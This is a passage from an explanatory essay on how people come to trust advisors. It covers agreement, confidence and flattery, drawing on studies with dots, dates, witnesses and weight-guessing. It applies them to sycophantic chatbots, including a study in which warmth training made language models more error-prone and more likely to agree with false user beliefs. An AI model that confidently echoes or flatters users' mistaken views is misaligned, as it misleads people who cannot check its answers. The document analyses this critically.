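Under both rules that work without feedback, the echo scores higher than an advisor who never makes a mistake. This would happen with other numbers too. As long as the judge thinks their own answer is more likely right than wrong, agreeing scores higher than disagreeing, so no advisor can outscore one that always agrees. Under the confidence rule, the echo's score is the judge's average confidence, so an overconfident judge will overrate the echo by exactly as much as they overrate themselves.

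The judge's estimate of the advisor's accuracy then determines how far the advice should move the judge. The model assumes that the judge treats the advisor as independent, so agreement from an advisor with an estimated accuracy of 0.75 multiplies the judge's odds of being right by 0.75 / 0.25 = 3. A judge who was 60 percent sure becomes 82 percent sure. If the advisor only echoes the judge, the judge should have stayed at 60 percent.

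Pescetelli and Yeung use the rules to show what trust would look like if people used a given kind of information. They don't claim that anyone computes these averages. The experiments tested whether people behave as if they do.

### Three experiments with dots

In all three experiments, participants saw two boxes of about 200 dots each for 0.16 seconds and judged which box had more. The computer kept adjusting the difficulty so that everyone was right about 71 percent of the time. Participants marked their answer and their confidence on a single scale, heard an advisor give an opinion, and then answered again. The advisors were photographs of faces with recorded voices, and the computer selected what each one would say. Half of the participants heard a beep whenever their final answer was wrong, while the rest never learned whether a particular answer was right.

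The researchers measured stated trust by combining questionnaire answers about each advisor into one score. They measured influence as the change in participants' confidence after agreement minus the change after disagreement. Unlike the standard weight of advice, this measure still works when the advisor agrees.

The first experiment had 46 participants and four advisors who answered independently. Two advisors were right 80 percent of the time and two 60 percent. Participants trusted the accurate advisors more and shifted their own answers further toward those advisors' answers, and feedback made no detectable difference to either result. They also preferred advisors who sounded sure only when they were right. When the 23 participants without feedback were analysed alone, the difference in stated trust narrowly missed significance, but the difference in influence was clear. So people can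 learn something about who is accurate without seeing the correct answers, at least while the advisors are independent.

The second experiment, with another 46 people, varied agreement and accuracy independently. Two advisors were right about 80 percent of the time and two about 60 percent. Within each pair, one agreed with the participant on about 80 percent of trials and the other on about 60 percent. The researchers did this by setting separate rates of agreement for the participant's right and wrong answers. The accurate but less agreeable advisor endorsed 79 percent of right answers and 17 percent of wrong ones. The inaccurate but agreeable advisor, the one most like a sycophant, endorsed 79 percent of right answers and 83 percent of wrong ones. Because it agreed slightly more often with wrong answers, anyone who understood it would have become very slightly less confident when it agreed.

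Without feedback, participants gave the agreeable advisors much higher trust ratings than the others, but rated the accurate advisors no higher than the inaccurate ones. Their ratings of accuracy alone showed a similar pattern, so they were not just reporting which advisors they liked. Agreement and accuracy both increased an advisor's influence, but agreement had the larger effect, and the effect of accuracy was only just statistically significant.

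With feedback, accuracy had about three times as large an effect on stated trust as agreement did, by the researchers' measure of effect size. But agreement still increased both trust and influence, even though participants could have learned from the beeps that the agreeable advisors were no more accurate than the less agreeable ones. The preprint suggests confirmation bias as a reason, since people may give more weight to the times an advisor backs them up than to the times it doesn't.

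Feedback clearly made stated trust sensitive to accuracy, which it otherwise wasn't. Agreement also had less effect in the group that got feedback, but the difference between the two groups was small enough to be chance.

The finding that influence tracked accuracy without feedback is also open to some doubt. Pescetelli and Yeung interpret it as a sign that people give more weight to an advisor's agreement when they are confident in their own answer. People tend to be surer when they are right, so an advisor who mostly endorses their right answers will mostly agree with them when they feel sure. But participants could have been more influenced by the accurate advisors without having learned anything about them. Three-quarters of the accurate, agreeable advisor's objections were to wrong answers, compared with a quarter of the inaccurate, agreeable advisor's. Participants were probably less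 sure of their wrong answers and so easier to move, whoever was objecting. The researchers mention a distortion of this kind when explaining the design of their third experiment.

The agreeable advisors had more influence than the less agreeable ones, both when they agreed with participants and when they disagreed. Participants had evidently formed a view of each advisor and carried it from trial to trial. If this extends to chatbots, people should give more weight to an objection from a chatbot that usually agrees with them than to the same objection from a less agreeable one.

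The third experiment was meant to isolate the role of confidence. The analysis included 48 people, 25 with feedback and 23 without. All three advisors were right 70 percent of the time and agreed with the participant on 58 percent of trials, but they differed in when they agreed. When the participant was right, a "bias-sharing" advisor agreed 80 percent of the time if the participant felt sure and 60 percent if unsure. An "anti-bias" advisor did the reverse, and an "unbiased" one agreed 70 percent of the time regardless of confidence. The labels are a little misleading because the experiment didn't give participants a bias. It imitated the pattern of agreement that shared biases would produce.

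Without feedback, participants trusted the bias-sharing advisor most and were most influenced by it. Its lead over the unbiased advisor was clear, but its lead over the anti-bias advisor was small enough to be chance. This result fits the theory poorly, because the anti-bias advisor most often contradicted people when they felt sure and so should have come last. When the researchers applied the confidence rule to the participants' own trials, the rule did rank that advisor last, but it couldn't separate the bias-sharing advisor from the unbiased one, although participants clearly favoured the bias-sharing one. However, across the no-feedback groups of all three experiments, the confidence rule predicted people's confidence after advice slightly better than the consensus rule did.

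The order reversed when participants received feedback. They trusted the anti-bias advisor most and the bias-sharing one least, although all three were equally accurate. The anti-bias advisor was the most useful because it tended to confirm right answers that participants were unsure of and might otherwise have abandoned. An advisor who agrees mainly when people already feel sure tells them little. People with feedback seem to have noticed this, while those without it preferred the less helpful advisor or at best couldn't tell which was more helpful.

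Pescetelli and Yeung also simulated what happens when whole groups judge one another by these rules. Half of the simulated agents started with a lean toward answer A and half toward answer B, and each made a thousand judgments with advice from others. When agents always learned the correct answer, the leans disappeared. When they rarely learned it and sought advice from whoever they trusted most, each half came to consult mainly its own members, and in some runs the leans became extreme. When the agents' judgments had no random error, some lean remained even if they learned the correct answer after 80 percent of decisions. These effects appeared without any flattery among the agents. A sycophantic advisor would presumably strengthen them, since it shares the lean of whoever consults it.

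### Choosing whom to ask

People can usually choose where to get advice, and an advisor they trust but never consult has no effect on them. Jaquiery's thesis chapter *Psychology of advisor choice* reports a series of experiments from the same laboratory in which people got to know two advisors and then chose, question by question, which one to hear from. Some experiments used the dots and never gave feedback on the advice. Others asked about the dates of twentieth-century events and gave about half the participants feedback while they were getting to know the advisors. Nobody received feedback while choosing.

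| Choice between | Task | Feedback | People | Average share choosing the first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate and inaccurate | Dots | No | 50 | 57% |
| | Dates | No | 28 | 45% |
| | Dates | Yes | 34 | 67% |
| More and less agreeable | Dots | No | 50 | 61% |
| | Dates | No | 35 | 63% |
| | Dates | Yes | 39 | 52% |
| Accurate and agreeable | Dots | No | 50 | 54% |
| | Dates | No | 14 | 49% |
| | Dates | Yes | 19 | 81% |

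The shares of 57, 61, 63, 67 and 81 percent differ reliably from an even split, and the others don't.

The second group of rows is the most direct test of whether people seek out agreement. In the dots version, both advisors were right 71 percent of the time, but one agreed with the participant on 77 percent of trials and the other on 52 percent. Participants picked the more agreeable one 61 percent of the time. Many had no preference, but nearly all of those who did preferred the agreeable advisor. This is good evidence that people favor agreement, but the effect is modest. Participants picked whichever advisor was at the top of the screen 66 percent of the time. Both advisors appeared there about equally often, so position didn't bias the comparison, but it seems to have influenced choices more than agreement did.

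In Jaquiery's next dots experiment, an accurate advisor endorsed 80 percent of participants' right answers and 20 percent of their wrong ones. An agreeable advisor endorsed 80 percent of both, so its agreement didn't indicate whether an answer was right. During the familiarisation trials, participants became about 5 percentage points more accurate after hearing from the accurate advisor and no more accurate after hearing from the agreeable one. Jaquiery predicted that people without feedback would still prefer the agreeable advisor, but they chose the accurate one 54 percent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance.

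Participants differed a good deal in which advisor they preferred, which the average doesn't show. About half had a statistically significant preference for one advisor, and some chose the same one nearly every time. These preferences were split almost evenly between the two advisors. Neither participants' own accuracy nor how well their confidence matched it clearly predicted which advisor they preferred.

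The dates version made the contrast easier to see. Participants placed a marker on a timeline to show when an event had happened. The accurate advisor then placed its marker near the true date, while the agreeable one placed its marker near the participant's. After fourteen trials with each advisor, the 19 people who got feedback chose the accurate advisor 81 percent of the time. The 14 people without feedback chose it 49 percent of the time, and their preferences again spanned the full range between the two advisors. An earlier run of the experiment had found a similarly even spread.

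With only fourteen people, the margin of error on the 49 percent runs from 29 to 68, so a real average preference in either direction could have gone unnoticed. The dates experiments also kept each advisor in the same place on the screen for every participant, a design flaw that could have made a preference for the top position look like a preference for an advisor. But the groups with and without feedback saw the same layout, so position alone is unlikely to explain why one group chose the accurate advisor so much more often than the other.

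The prediction may have failed partly because some people noticed that one advisor was echoing them. When Jaquiery asked afterwards what distinguished the two advisors, several participants wrote that one of them tended to reflect their own answer. Yaniv's participants never noticed that their advice was derived from their own estimates, but it was always at least 15 years away from them. The echo is much easier to notice when the advice is repeatedly within a few years of one's own guess and a timeline shows both. People may also differ in what they want from advice. The less agreeable advisor is harder to predict and so more interesting to hear from, and participants who suspect their own answer is wrong have good reason to ask somebody who might object, so they could trust the agreeable advisor more and still consult the other one.

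Jaquiery also tested whether people prefer the bias-sharing advisor and found very little preference. In a laboratory experiment with 24 people, participants chose it over the anti-bias advisor 55 percent of the time, which could easily be chance, and its advice was no more influential. In an online version with 50 people and more extreme advisors, participants chose it 47 percent of the time. Laboratory participants slightly preferred it when they were moderately sure of their answer, but online participants did not. Jaquiery concludes that confidence-weighted agreement is unlikely to be the main factor in which advisor people choose. Together with the odd ranking in Pescetelli and Yeung's third experiment, these results leave the confidence part of the hypothesis much less well supported than the agreement part.

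In the laboratory experiment, participants who rated one advisor as more accurate or more trustworthy than the other also tended to choose it more often, but their choices had no detectable relationship to how likeable they found each advisor. With 24 participants this is only suggestive, but it fits the idea that people are drawn to agreement partly because they take it as a sign of competence. It is also weak evidence against the idea that they simply enjoy the company of those who agree with them.

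### The same shortcut with machine-learning models

The advisors in the dots experiments had human faces or, in the online versions, just colours and numbers. Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, tested whether people judge a machine-learning model the same way. Each participant, recruited online, read 22 facts about a dater and their partner on a real speed date, such as their ages and how attractive one found the other, and predicted whether the dater would want to meet the partner again. The model then gave its own prediction, and the participant made a final one.

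In a pilot study with 315 people, Lu and Yin identified cases in which people felt sure of their predictions, though they were not always right. In the first experiment, participants worked through 20 of these cases with a model that gave the popular answer on 40, 70 or 100 percent of them, depending on the group. Nobody learned how accurate the model was. Lu and Yin then measured how willing participants were to follow it on ten more cases, which were the same for everyone. They had predicted that people would rely more on a model that had agreed with them more often, and the level of agreement did significantly affect reliance.

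The second experiment was the same, except that between the two phases participants learned the model's overall accuracy on the first 20 cases, which was either 50 or 80 percent. They never learned which predictions had been right. After that, their reliance depended mostly on the accuracy figure, and earlier agreement no longer made a difference. This is encouraging, because someone could supply such a figure to users who will never check an answer for themselves. In the dots experiment, by contrast, agreement kept some of its effect despite feedback on every trial. The tasks and measures differ too much to say why, but a stated percentage may be easier to use than a long series of beeps, which people have to keep count of for each advisor.

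A third experiment varied how sure people felt when the model agreed with them and when it disagreed. Disagreement on cases where people felt sure reduced their reliance on the model if it had agreed with them mainly on other cases where they felt sure, but made no difference if it had agreed mainly on cases where they were unsure. Under a simple version of the confidence rule, such disagreement would reduce reliance in both situations. People appear to take their own confidence into account, but in a more complicated way than the rule describes.

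Unlike a sycophantic chatbot, Lu and Yin's model gave the answer most people gave, regardless of what the individual participant had said, so some participants would have found it less agreeable than intended. People may also have assumed that a model trained on data had reached its predictions independently, which would make its agreement some evidence that they were right. That assumption is unwarranted for a chatbot that has just read the user's opinion, although users may make it anyway.

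### Questions that never supply feedback

Jaquiery's results suggest that some people will discount constant agreement on their own, but that a group will shift toward the better advisor only if its members find out who was right. Average preference for the accurate advisor rose from 49 percent to 81 percent with feedback. Without feedback, people who preferred the accurate advisor were offset by people who preferred the agreeable one. If AI users behave the same way, then on questions where they find out the answer, such as whether a piece of code runs, they should come to discount a system that only tells them what they already think. On questions where they don't find out, some users will discount it and others will trust it more, and there is no reason to expect average trust to fall.

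Personal and moral questions are mostly of the second kind. A user who stormed out on a sister and hears from a chatbot that leaving was healthy gets no feedback like the beep in the dots experiment. If the sister stays angry, the user can blame her character as easily as the advice. Lu and Yin point out that feedback on a decision may take years, and that the decision itself sometimes makes feedback impossible, as when a college never learns how the students it turned away would have done. Similarly, a user who takes the chatbot's advice and doesn't apologise will never see what an apology would have achieved.

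Confidence could make this worse. If people give more weight to agreement when they are surer of their own view, a chatbot gains the most trust by endorsing what its user is certain of, and many people are very certain that they were right in a quarrel. The evidence for this confidence weighting is mixed, including failed attempts to find it in people's choices, so this part of the prediction is less certain than the rest.

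Feedback doesn't fully correct how people judge advisors. Participants in Pescetelli and Yeung's second experiment received feedback but still gave agreeable advisors extra credit, and Zonca and colleagues' participants made poor use of their best advisors despite full feedback. The prediction is only that people need feedback to discount agreeable advisors systematically, and even with it they may often discount them less than an ideal judge would.

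Results from the experiments on dots and dates may not carry over to family quarrels. Jaquiery notes that research on how people choose news and political information usually explains a preference for agreement by the wish to protect one's beliefs or self-image, and that the evidence for this is only moderate. If such motives exist, they were largely absent from these experiments, because hardly anyone's self-image depends on counting dots, but they would be strong in a conversation about one's own conduct. Agreement should then attract people more than the 61 percent figure suggests. However, the agreeable advisors in the dots experiments still disagreed about one time in five. It is easier to recognise that an AI is just repeating the user's view if it never disagrees, and this could make its agreement less attractive. Only Lu and Yin's experiments had an advisor that matched the popular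 answer every time.

Most people also use the same chatbot for both kinds of question. In Lu and Yin's second experiment, people who learned the model's overall score on one set of cases applied it to the next set, and stopped paying attention to how often the model had agreed with them. No experiment here tested whether trust carries over from one subject to another. If it does, users who have found a chatbot reliable on code and spreadsheets will also trust it in a conversation about the sister, where nothing they can observe would correct that trust.

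## What a confident advisor gains and risks

People who can't check an advisor's answers judge the advisor by how confident it sounds as well as by whether it agrees with them, and they tend to take confidence as a sign of knowledge. A chatbot that assures users they are right therefore has both agreement and confidence in its favour, whether or not the users are right.

### The confidence heuristic

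Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, named this habit the "confidence heuristic". College students evaluated two fictional financial advisors who had each judged how likely various stocks were to rise. One advisor was reasonably well calibrated, meaning that their confidence roughly matched how often they were right. The other was overconfident and gave more extreme probabilities. Students tended to prefer the overconfident advisor in all three experiments. According to Wake Forest University's news release *WFU study finds preference for overconfident financial advisors* (2001), both advisors correctly predicted the same number of stocks out of 24, yet two thirds of the students would rather have hired the overconfident one.

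The students thought the overconfident advisor knew more, and in the third experiment confidence also affected how many correct predictions they believed an advisor had made. Both beliefs were related to which advisor they preferred. Using confidence as a rule of thumb isn't foolish, since people are often surer when they are right. But Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, point out that the link between confidence and accuracy can be weak, and that some studies have found none.

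It isn't clear who is most susceptible to an overconfident advisor. Price and Stone found signs that people who enjoy thinking hard preferred one more strongly. *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* reports nearly the opposite, that reflective thinkers see moderately confident advisors as more expert than highly confident ones. It also reports that people take variation in an advisor's confidence as a sign of expertise, so an advisor can sound less sure on average and still look more expert if its confidence varies more from one prediction to the next.

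### The penalty for a confident mistake

Confidence can backfire when people see the advisor make a mistake. Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007) tested this with courtroom witnesses in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility*, and Jarrett (2007) describes their two experiments in *Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error*. In one, 48 students each read one of four versions of a trial transcript, so only about a dozen can have read each version. When the witness made no visible mistake, students found her more credible if she claimed to be absolutely sure. In other versions, she put a thief's departure an hour and a half earlier than the victim did, and students found the confident witness less credible than the uncertain one.

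In the other experiment, 103 participants judged two witnesses who gave conflicting accounts of a car accident. Participants believed the confident witness more until they learned that both witnesses had been mistaken about what they were doing earlier that day. Then they believed the unconfident one more. This suggests that a confident mistake about an unrelated matter can damage trust in the main testimony. If this applies to chatbots, a confident error about a train time might make a user doubt the chatbot's view of a family quarrel.

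MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney conclude that people assume confidence is a valid cue until they get evidence about an informant's calibration, and then go by the calibration. *You Seem Certain but You Were Wrong Before* describes an experiment with two witnesses who were each right once and wrong once. One sounded confident both times, the other only when right. Both then gave further testimony confidently, and adults believed the better-calibrated witness. Adults distracted by another task believed the witness who had been confident both times, as did children aged five and six. Noticing calibration evidently takes some attention, which chatbot users may lack when they are busy with other work.

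A confident error ought to reduce trust more than a tentative one. Suppose a judge thinks an advisor's stated confidence is equally likely to be honest or a bluff, and that a bluffer is right 30 percent of the time. An honest advisor who claims to be 95 percent sure is wrong 5 percent of the time, while a bluffer is wrong 70 percent of the time. One mistake therefore multiplies the odds of honesty by 0.05 / 0.70, or 1/14, and the judge's belief that the advisor is honest drops from 50 percent to about 7 percent. A correct answer multiplies the odds by only 0.95 / 0.30, or about 3.2, so the advisor needs three correct answers to make up for one mistake. If the advisor claims to be only 30 percent sure, a mistake gives the judge no evidence about honesty, because an honest advisor and a bluffer would be wrong equally often.

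Sah and colleagues tested how large the penalty is in practice. In their first study, 184 people, mostly students, estimated people's weights from head-and-shoulders photographs. An advisor who had supposedly seen the full-body pictures then gave a ten-pound range and a confidence level, which averaged 95 percent for confident advisors and 30 percent for unsure ones. Accurate advisors were right about all the first five photographs, and inaccurate ones were wrong about all five, by 20 to 40 pounds. Participants learned the true weight each time. A second study, with 377 people and five photographs, repeated this for some participants and varied the feedback for others. Participants rated their advisor's credibility on a five-point scale.

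| Advisor | Rating, first study | Rating, second study with free feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Right and confident | 4.00 | 4.41 |
| Right and unsure | 3.67 | 4.27 |
| Wrong and unsure | 2.84 | 2.98 |
| Wrong and confident | 2.23 | 2.39 |

The confident advisors who were always wrong got the lowest ratings, as the calibration account predicts. But the extra penalty for confidence was only about 0.6 points, even after five confident mistakes in a row. In the first study, participants then judged five more photographs, on which the advisors stated no confidence and participants got no feedback. They gave accurate advisors a weight of 0.84 and inaccurate ones 0.54, and the advisors' earlier confidence made no reliable difference. So participants still moved about halfway toward the estimates of advisors they had just seen fail five times. Sah and colleagues' version of the measure ignores the direction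 of the move, which may overstate this movement a little, and the story about full-body pictures gave participants a reason to keep listening.

### When checking is impossible or costs something

In the second study, one group got free feedback on the advisor's accuracy, another got none, and a third could buy it for one lottery ticket per photograph. A good estimate earned at most two tickets. How much weight participants gave the advice depended on the advisor's confidence only in the two groups without free feedback.

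| Feedback | Weight given to confident advisors | Weight given to unsure advisors |
|---|---|---|
| Free | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| For a price | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| None | 0.93 | 0.60 |

The difference in the first row could be due to chance. Without feedback, participants couldn't tell accurate advisors from inaccurate ones, and they shifted their answers almost all the way to a confident advisor's.

The group that had to pay for feedback is the most like chatbot users, who can usually look something up if they make the effort. Only 44 percent ever bought feedback, and they bought it for fewer of the five photographs when the advisor was confident (0.63 on average) than when the advisor was unsure (1.58). Confidence thus made advisors more persuasive and their mistakes less likely to be discovered.

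People who never paid gave confident advisors a weight of 0.83 and unsure ones 0.42, while those who paid at least once gave both about 0.68. The buyers chose to buy, so they may already have differed from the non-buyers. The non-buyers rated their advisors as less credible than the buyers did, yet confident advisors influenced them a great deal. Asking the non-buyers only how much they trusted their advisors would not have revealed this influence.

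Price and Stone's students knew something about the advisors' records but still preferred the overconfident one, while the mock jurors turned against the confident witness. Sah and colleagues suspect the results differed because the students' task took more effort. One glaring mistake by a witness is easy to notice, but judging an advisor's calibration over a series of stock forecasts means comparing many stated probabilities with the outcomes.

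### Unsure advisors and uncertain advice

An advisor can be uncertain about an outcome but confident in the advice. A weather forecaster who gives a 70 percent chance of rain may have no doubts about the forecast, while one who says "I'm not sure, but I think it will rain" gives people a reason to doubt the forecaster. In *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?*, Gaertig and Simmons (2018) tested whether people dislike both kinds of uncertainty. Across 11 studies, 4,806 participants received advice, made a forecast, and then rated the advice or chose between two advisors.

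In the research described in Chicago Booth's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence*, participants judged advisors who said they were "not sure" less favourably than confident ones, as in earlier research. But they did not object to advisors who gave a range of outcomes, a numerical probability, or a statement that one event was more likely than another. When they had to choose, they were more likely to pick the advisor who gave uncertain advice. The one exception mentioned is that participants disliked it when an otherwise confident advisor added "probably". The title of *“I am certain” is less credible than “It is certain”* (2024) gives a related finding about wording.

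The result is hard to reconcile with the stock-market experiments, where both advisors gave probabilities and students preferred the more extreme ones. The contrast with a rival's moderate figures may not explain that preference, since the choice studies by Gaertig and Simmons also put two advisors side by side. The weight-guessing results fit better, since "your advisor is 30 percent confident" is a statement about the advisor. At the least, Gaertig and Simmons show that an honest advisor need not lose favour by admitting that an outcome is uncertain. A chatbot could tell the owner of a mediocre business plan, with full confidence, that most businesses of this kind fail within a few years.

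### How sure language models sound

A language model's confidence shows in the probability it assigns to its answer and in its wording. Users rarely see the probability, so most have only the wording to judge by. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared the two signals. Participants read a model's answer to a trivia or exam question with a short explanation, then estimated the probability that the answer was right. The experiments used 301 participants and three models that are now old (GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and a small version of GPT-4o).

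Participants generally overestimated the models' accuracy, at least on the exam questions. They were also poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. In random pairs of one right and one wrong answer, the models' internal confidence was higher for the right one 75 to 78 percent of the time. Participants' estimates were higher for the right one only about 59 or 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The models' explanations failed to convey most of the information in their internal confidence.

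Steyvers and colleagues then varied the wording. Participants believed an answer most when it began with "I am sure", less with "I am somewhat sure" and least with "I am not sure". They also believed longer explanations more, although the extra length didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. To simulate a model whose wording matches its internal confidence, the researchers kept only the cases where the two matched. Participants then estimated more accurately whether the model was right, but their own answers to the exam questions got no more accurate. Most of them didn't know the subjects. Participants chose the model's answer 82 percent of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33 percent of the time, compared with 39 percent for the model on the same questions.

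Later work confirms that wording affects how people respond to advice, but also that its effect is limited. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) cites earlier research in which English-language models were less accurate when they expressed certainty. In an experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people were more confident in their own decisions when the AI's certainty was high, but only by about a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale. *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) describes a finding that hedged answers lowered users' confidence and their acceptance of the advice but did not make the users more accurate. It also describes a study by Zhang and colleagues in which people followed high-confidence recommendations more readily than low-confidence ones but made no better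 decisions, because they struggled with the same cases as the AI.

Displaying a model's uncertainty can also discourage checking. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared ways of showing it. Marking uncertainty at the level of tokens, the words and word fragments a model produces, made people agree with the AI more. Marking it at the level of relations made people click fewer links and run fewer searches, apparently because they relied on the AI's uncertainty information instead of checking for themselves. In the weight-guessing study, by contrast, an unsure advisor prompted people to pay for more feedback.

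Even perfectly honest wording would leave some errors undetected. According to *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026), the chance that a right answer gets a higher confidence score than a wrong one is typically only 70 to 85 percent across methods and models on realistic factual questions. A model can estimate fairly well that a quarter of its answers are wrong without being able to identify which ones. In one of the paper's examples, cutting the error rate from 25 percent to 5 would require discarding more than half of the model's correct answers.

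### Training a model to be warm

Developers also train chatbots to sound warm. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) defines warmth as the degree to which a model's replies lead users to infer good intentions. Warmth is therefore a cue for moral trust, just as confidence is a cue for performance trust. The researchers took real conversations between people and chatbots, rewrote the chatbots' replies in a warmer style while trying to keep the content, and trained five models on the rewritten conversations. They compared each warm model with its original version on questions about medicine, trivia, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

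The warm models made more errors than the originals on all four sets of questions. The increase ranged from 4.9 percentage points on trivia to 8.6 on medicine and averaged 7.4, well below the 10 to 30 points given in the abstract. When the user included a wrong answer in the question, such as that London is the capital of France, the warm models' error rate was 11 points higher than the originals'. The gap was 12.1 points if the user also expressed an emotion, compared with 6.8 on plain questions. So more than half of the gap was present even without a mistaken user to agree with, and sycophancy added to it. When the user expressed sadness but offered no opinion, the gap still widened to 11.9 points.

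Several checks suggest that warmth itself caused the higher error rates. When three of the models were trained on cold, concise replies instead, their error rates rose by at most 3 points and fell by as much as 13. The warm models gave shorter replies, but length explained little of the gap. They also did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except for one small model on one test. Instructing a model to be warm, rather than training it, had a weaker and less consistent effect. The 2025 preprint *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* reports that such instructions raised one model's errors by as much as 14 points when users stated false beliefs.

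The study shows that a developer can make a model more sycophantic while only trying to make it friendlier. However, all five models date from 2024, and the researchers may have trained them differently from the way companies do. The study also measured what the models said without involving any users, so it can't show whether people trust a warm wrong answer more than a cold one.

### When a confident advisor repeats the user's mistake

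Suppose a tenant feels sure that the lease allows subletting, and a chatbot replies that it certainly does. If the tenant can't check, the chatbot should gain trust by agreeing and further trust by sounding certain. None of the experiments described here varied agreement and confidence in a way that would show whether the two gains add up. Sah and colleagues' advisors gave estimates that didn't depend on the participant's, and Steyvers and colleagues' participants didn't state an opinion for the model to repeat.

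A chatbot might also copy how sure the user sounds. It would then be exactly as well calibrated as the user, making confident mistakes only when the user did. Pescetelli and Yeung's participants preferred advisors who sounded sure only when right, and a user who is usually right when certain would credit the chatbot with the same quality.

Users penalize the chatbot for these mistakes only if they learn that the shared answer was wrong. Suppose a user gets 30 out of 100 questions wrong and the chatbot confidently confirms all 30 wrong answers. People paid for feedback on a confident advisor about 13 percent of the time, and a user who checked at that rate would discover about four of the mistakes. At the rate for unsure advisors, about 32 percent, the user would discover nine or ten. Agreement may reduce checking further, since people have little reason to look up an answer they already believe.

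When the tenant finds out about the mistake, perhaps from an angry landlord, they may or may not blame the chatbot. Tenants who asked because they wanted their reading of the lease checked may feel that the chatbot failed at the one thing they needed. Harvey and Fischer's results suggested that people also take advice partly to share responsibility, and those who do can blame the chatbot when things go wrong. But MacCoun and colleagues argue that credibility depends on whether a source was justified in its belief, so a tenant who still thinks the clause was easy to misread may excuse the chatbot for misreading it too. Blaming the chatbot for being so sure would also mean admitting that they had been too sure themselves.

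None of these studies tests which reaction is more common. In the courtroom experiments, only the witnesses made the mistakes. The same was true of the inaccurate advisors in the weight-guessing task, unless a participant guessed the same wrong range.

A careful user should learn a lot about an advisor from a shared mistake. On a question with two options, an advisor who always echoes the user will share every mistake, while an independent advisor who is right 80 percent of the time will share only 20 percent of them. Discovering a shared mistake therefore multiplies the odds that the advisor is an echo by 1 / 0.2 = 5. Discovering a shared correct answer multiplies them by only 1 / 0.8 = 1.25, so about seven shared correct answers provide as much evidence of echoing as one shared mistake. But if the user decides that nine out of ten competent advisors would have got the question wrong, a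 shared mistake multiplies the odds by only 1 / 0.9, or about 1.1, and the user learns almost nothing about the advisor.

An experiment could measure how often people make this excuse by using questions with several wrong answers. The advisor would confidently give the same wrong answer to people who had already chosen it and to people who had chosen a different wrong answer. Everyone would then learn the correct answer, and comparing how far trust fell in each group would show whether sharing a mistake protects the advisor.

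## When people suspect praise and when they believe it

Praise for a business plan is harder to check than a claim about whether a lease allows subletting. An entrepreneur can't test the praise before spending the money, and so has to judge it partly by why someone would offer it. Social psychologists have studied how people judge such praise since the 1960s as part of their work on ingratiation, which means trying to get someone to like you through praise, agreement or favours. Much of this work concerns employees who praise their bosses and salespeople who praise their customers.

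### The flatterer's problem

In *Ingratiation* (1964), the psychologist Edward Jones described a dilemma for flatterers. People have most reason to flatter those they depend on, but the dependence is usually visible and gives the target a reason to doubt the compliment. For example, a boss who gives a speech has more reason to doubt praise from an employee who is up for promotion than from a stranger in the audience, because the employee has far more to gain.

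The boss would be right to trust the stranger's compliment more than the employee's. Suppose half of the boss's speeches are good. If the stranger praises 90 percent of the good ones and 20 percent of the bad ones, the stranger's compliment multiplies the odds that the speech was good by 0.9 / 0.2 = 4.5, and the boss should be 82 percent sure it was good. If the employee praises 95 percent of the good ones and 85 percent of the bad ones, the employee's compliment multiplies the odds by only about 1.1, and the boss should be 53 percent sure. The speaker's motive matters only because it helps the boss estimate how often the speaker would praise a bad speech.

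Flattery works better than the dilemma suggests. In a meta-analysis, *Impact of Ingratiation on Judgments and Evaluations*, Gordon (1996) found that ingratiation slightly improved how people rated the flatterer's performance and had a significantly stronger effect on how much they liked the flatterer. The benefit varied with the tactic, how transparent it looked, and who was judging. Targets of flattery responded more favourably than onlookers did.

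In *Self-Serving Interpretations of Flattery* (2002), Vonk attributes this difference to the target's self-esteem. A compliment is pleasant to believe, and it is easier to believe if the person giving it is sincere. An onlooker gets no such pleasure and is freer to question the flatterer's sincerity. Vonk had found earlier, in *The Slime Effect* (1998), that people readily suspect and dislike someone who is nice to superiors.

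Onlookers are biased too. In *Observing flattery*, Chan and Sengupta studied people who saw someone else receive a seemingly sincere compliment. They proposed that onlookers may approve of the flatterer when they have time to think, but that they also compare themselves with the person being complimented, which makes their immediate reaction more negative. In four experiments, a customer in a store watched a salesperson flatter another customer's dress sense. The first confirmed that envy caused the negative reactions, according to a summary by the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST, 2016). Some of the gap between how targets and onlookers judge flatterers may therefore come from envy rather than better judgment.

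When an employee overpraises the boss, colleagues may roll their eyes or warn the boss. People usually talk to chatbots alone, so nobody else is there to react when a chatbot calls a business plan brilliant.

### Suspicion takes a motive and some attention

Another explanation for the gap is that targets are too busy to be suspicious. Someone talking to a salesperson has to listen, reply and decide what to buy, while an onlooker is free to think about the salesperson's motives. Campbell and Kirmani (2000) tested this in several experiments in *Consumers' Use of Persuasion Knowledge*. Persuasion knowledge is what consumers know about the motives and tactics of people trying to influence them. Nearly everyone has it, but Campbell and Kirmani proposed that people use it only when a motive comes to mind and they have enough attention to spare to consider it.

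Chen Xing's *Notes on Campbell & Kirmani (2000)* describes a design in which a salesperson flattered the customer either before the purchase, when the motive was obvious, or after it, when there was less to gain. Participants judged the salesperson's sincerity either as the customer, with their attention occupied, or as an onlooker with attention to spare.

When a salesperson flattered a customer before the purchase, both customers and onlookers thought the salesperson less sincere. When the flattery came afterwards, onlookers were still suspicious but customers were more trusting. Busy customers became more suspicious if the researchers had first used something unrelated to shopping to make them think about ulterior motives, and unoccupied onlookers became less suspicious if the researchers had first led them to think about something else. Reminders of persuasion tactics in general didn't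 have the same effect as reminders of motives.

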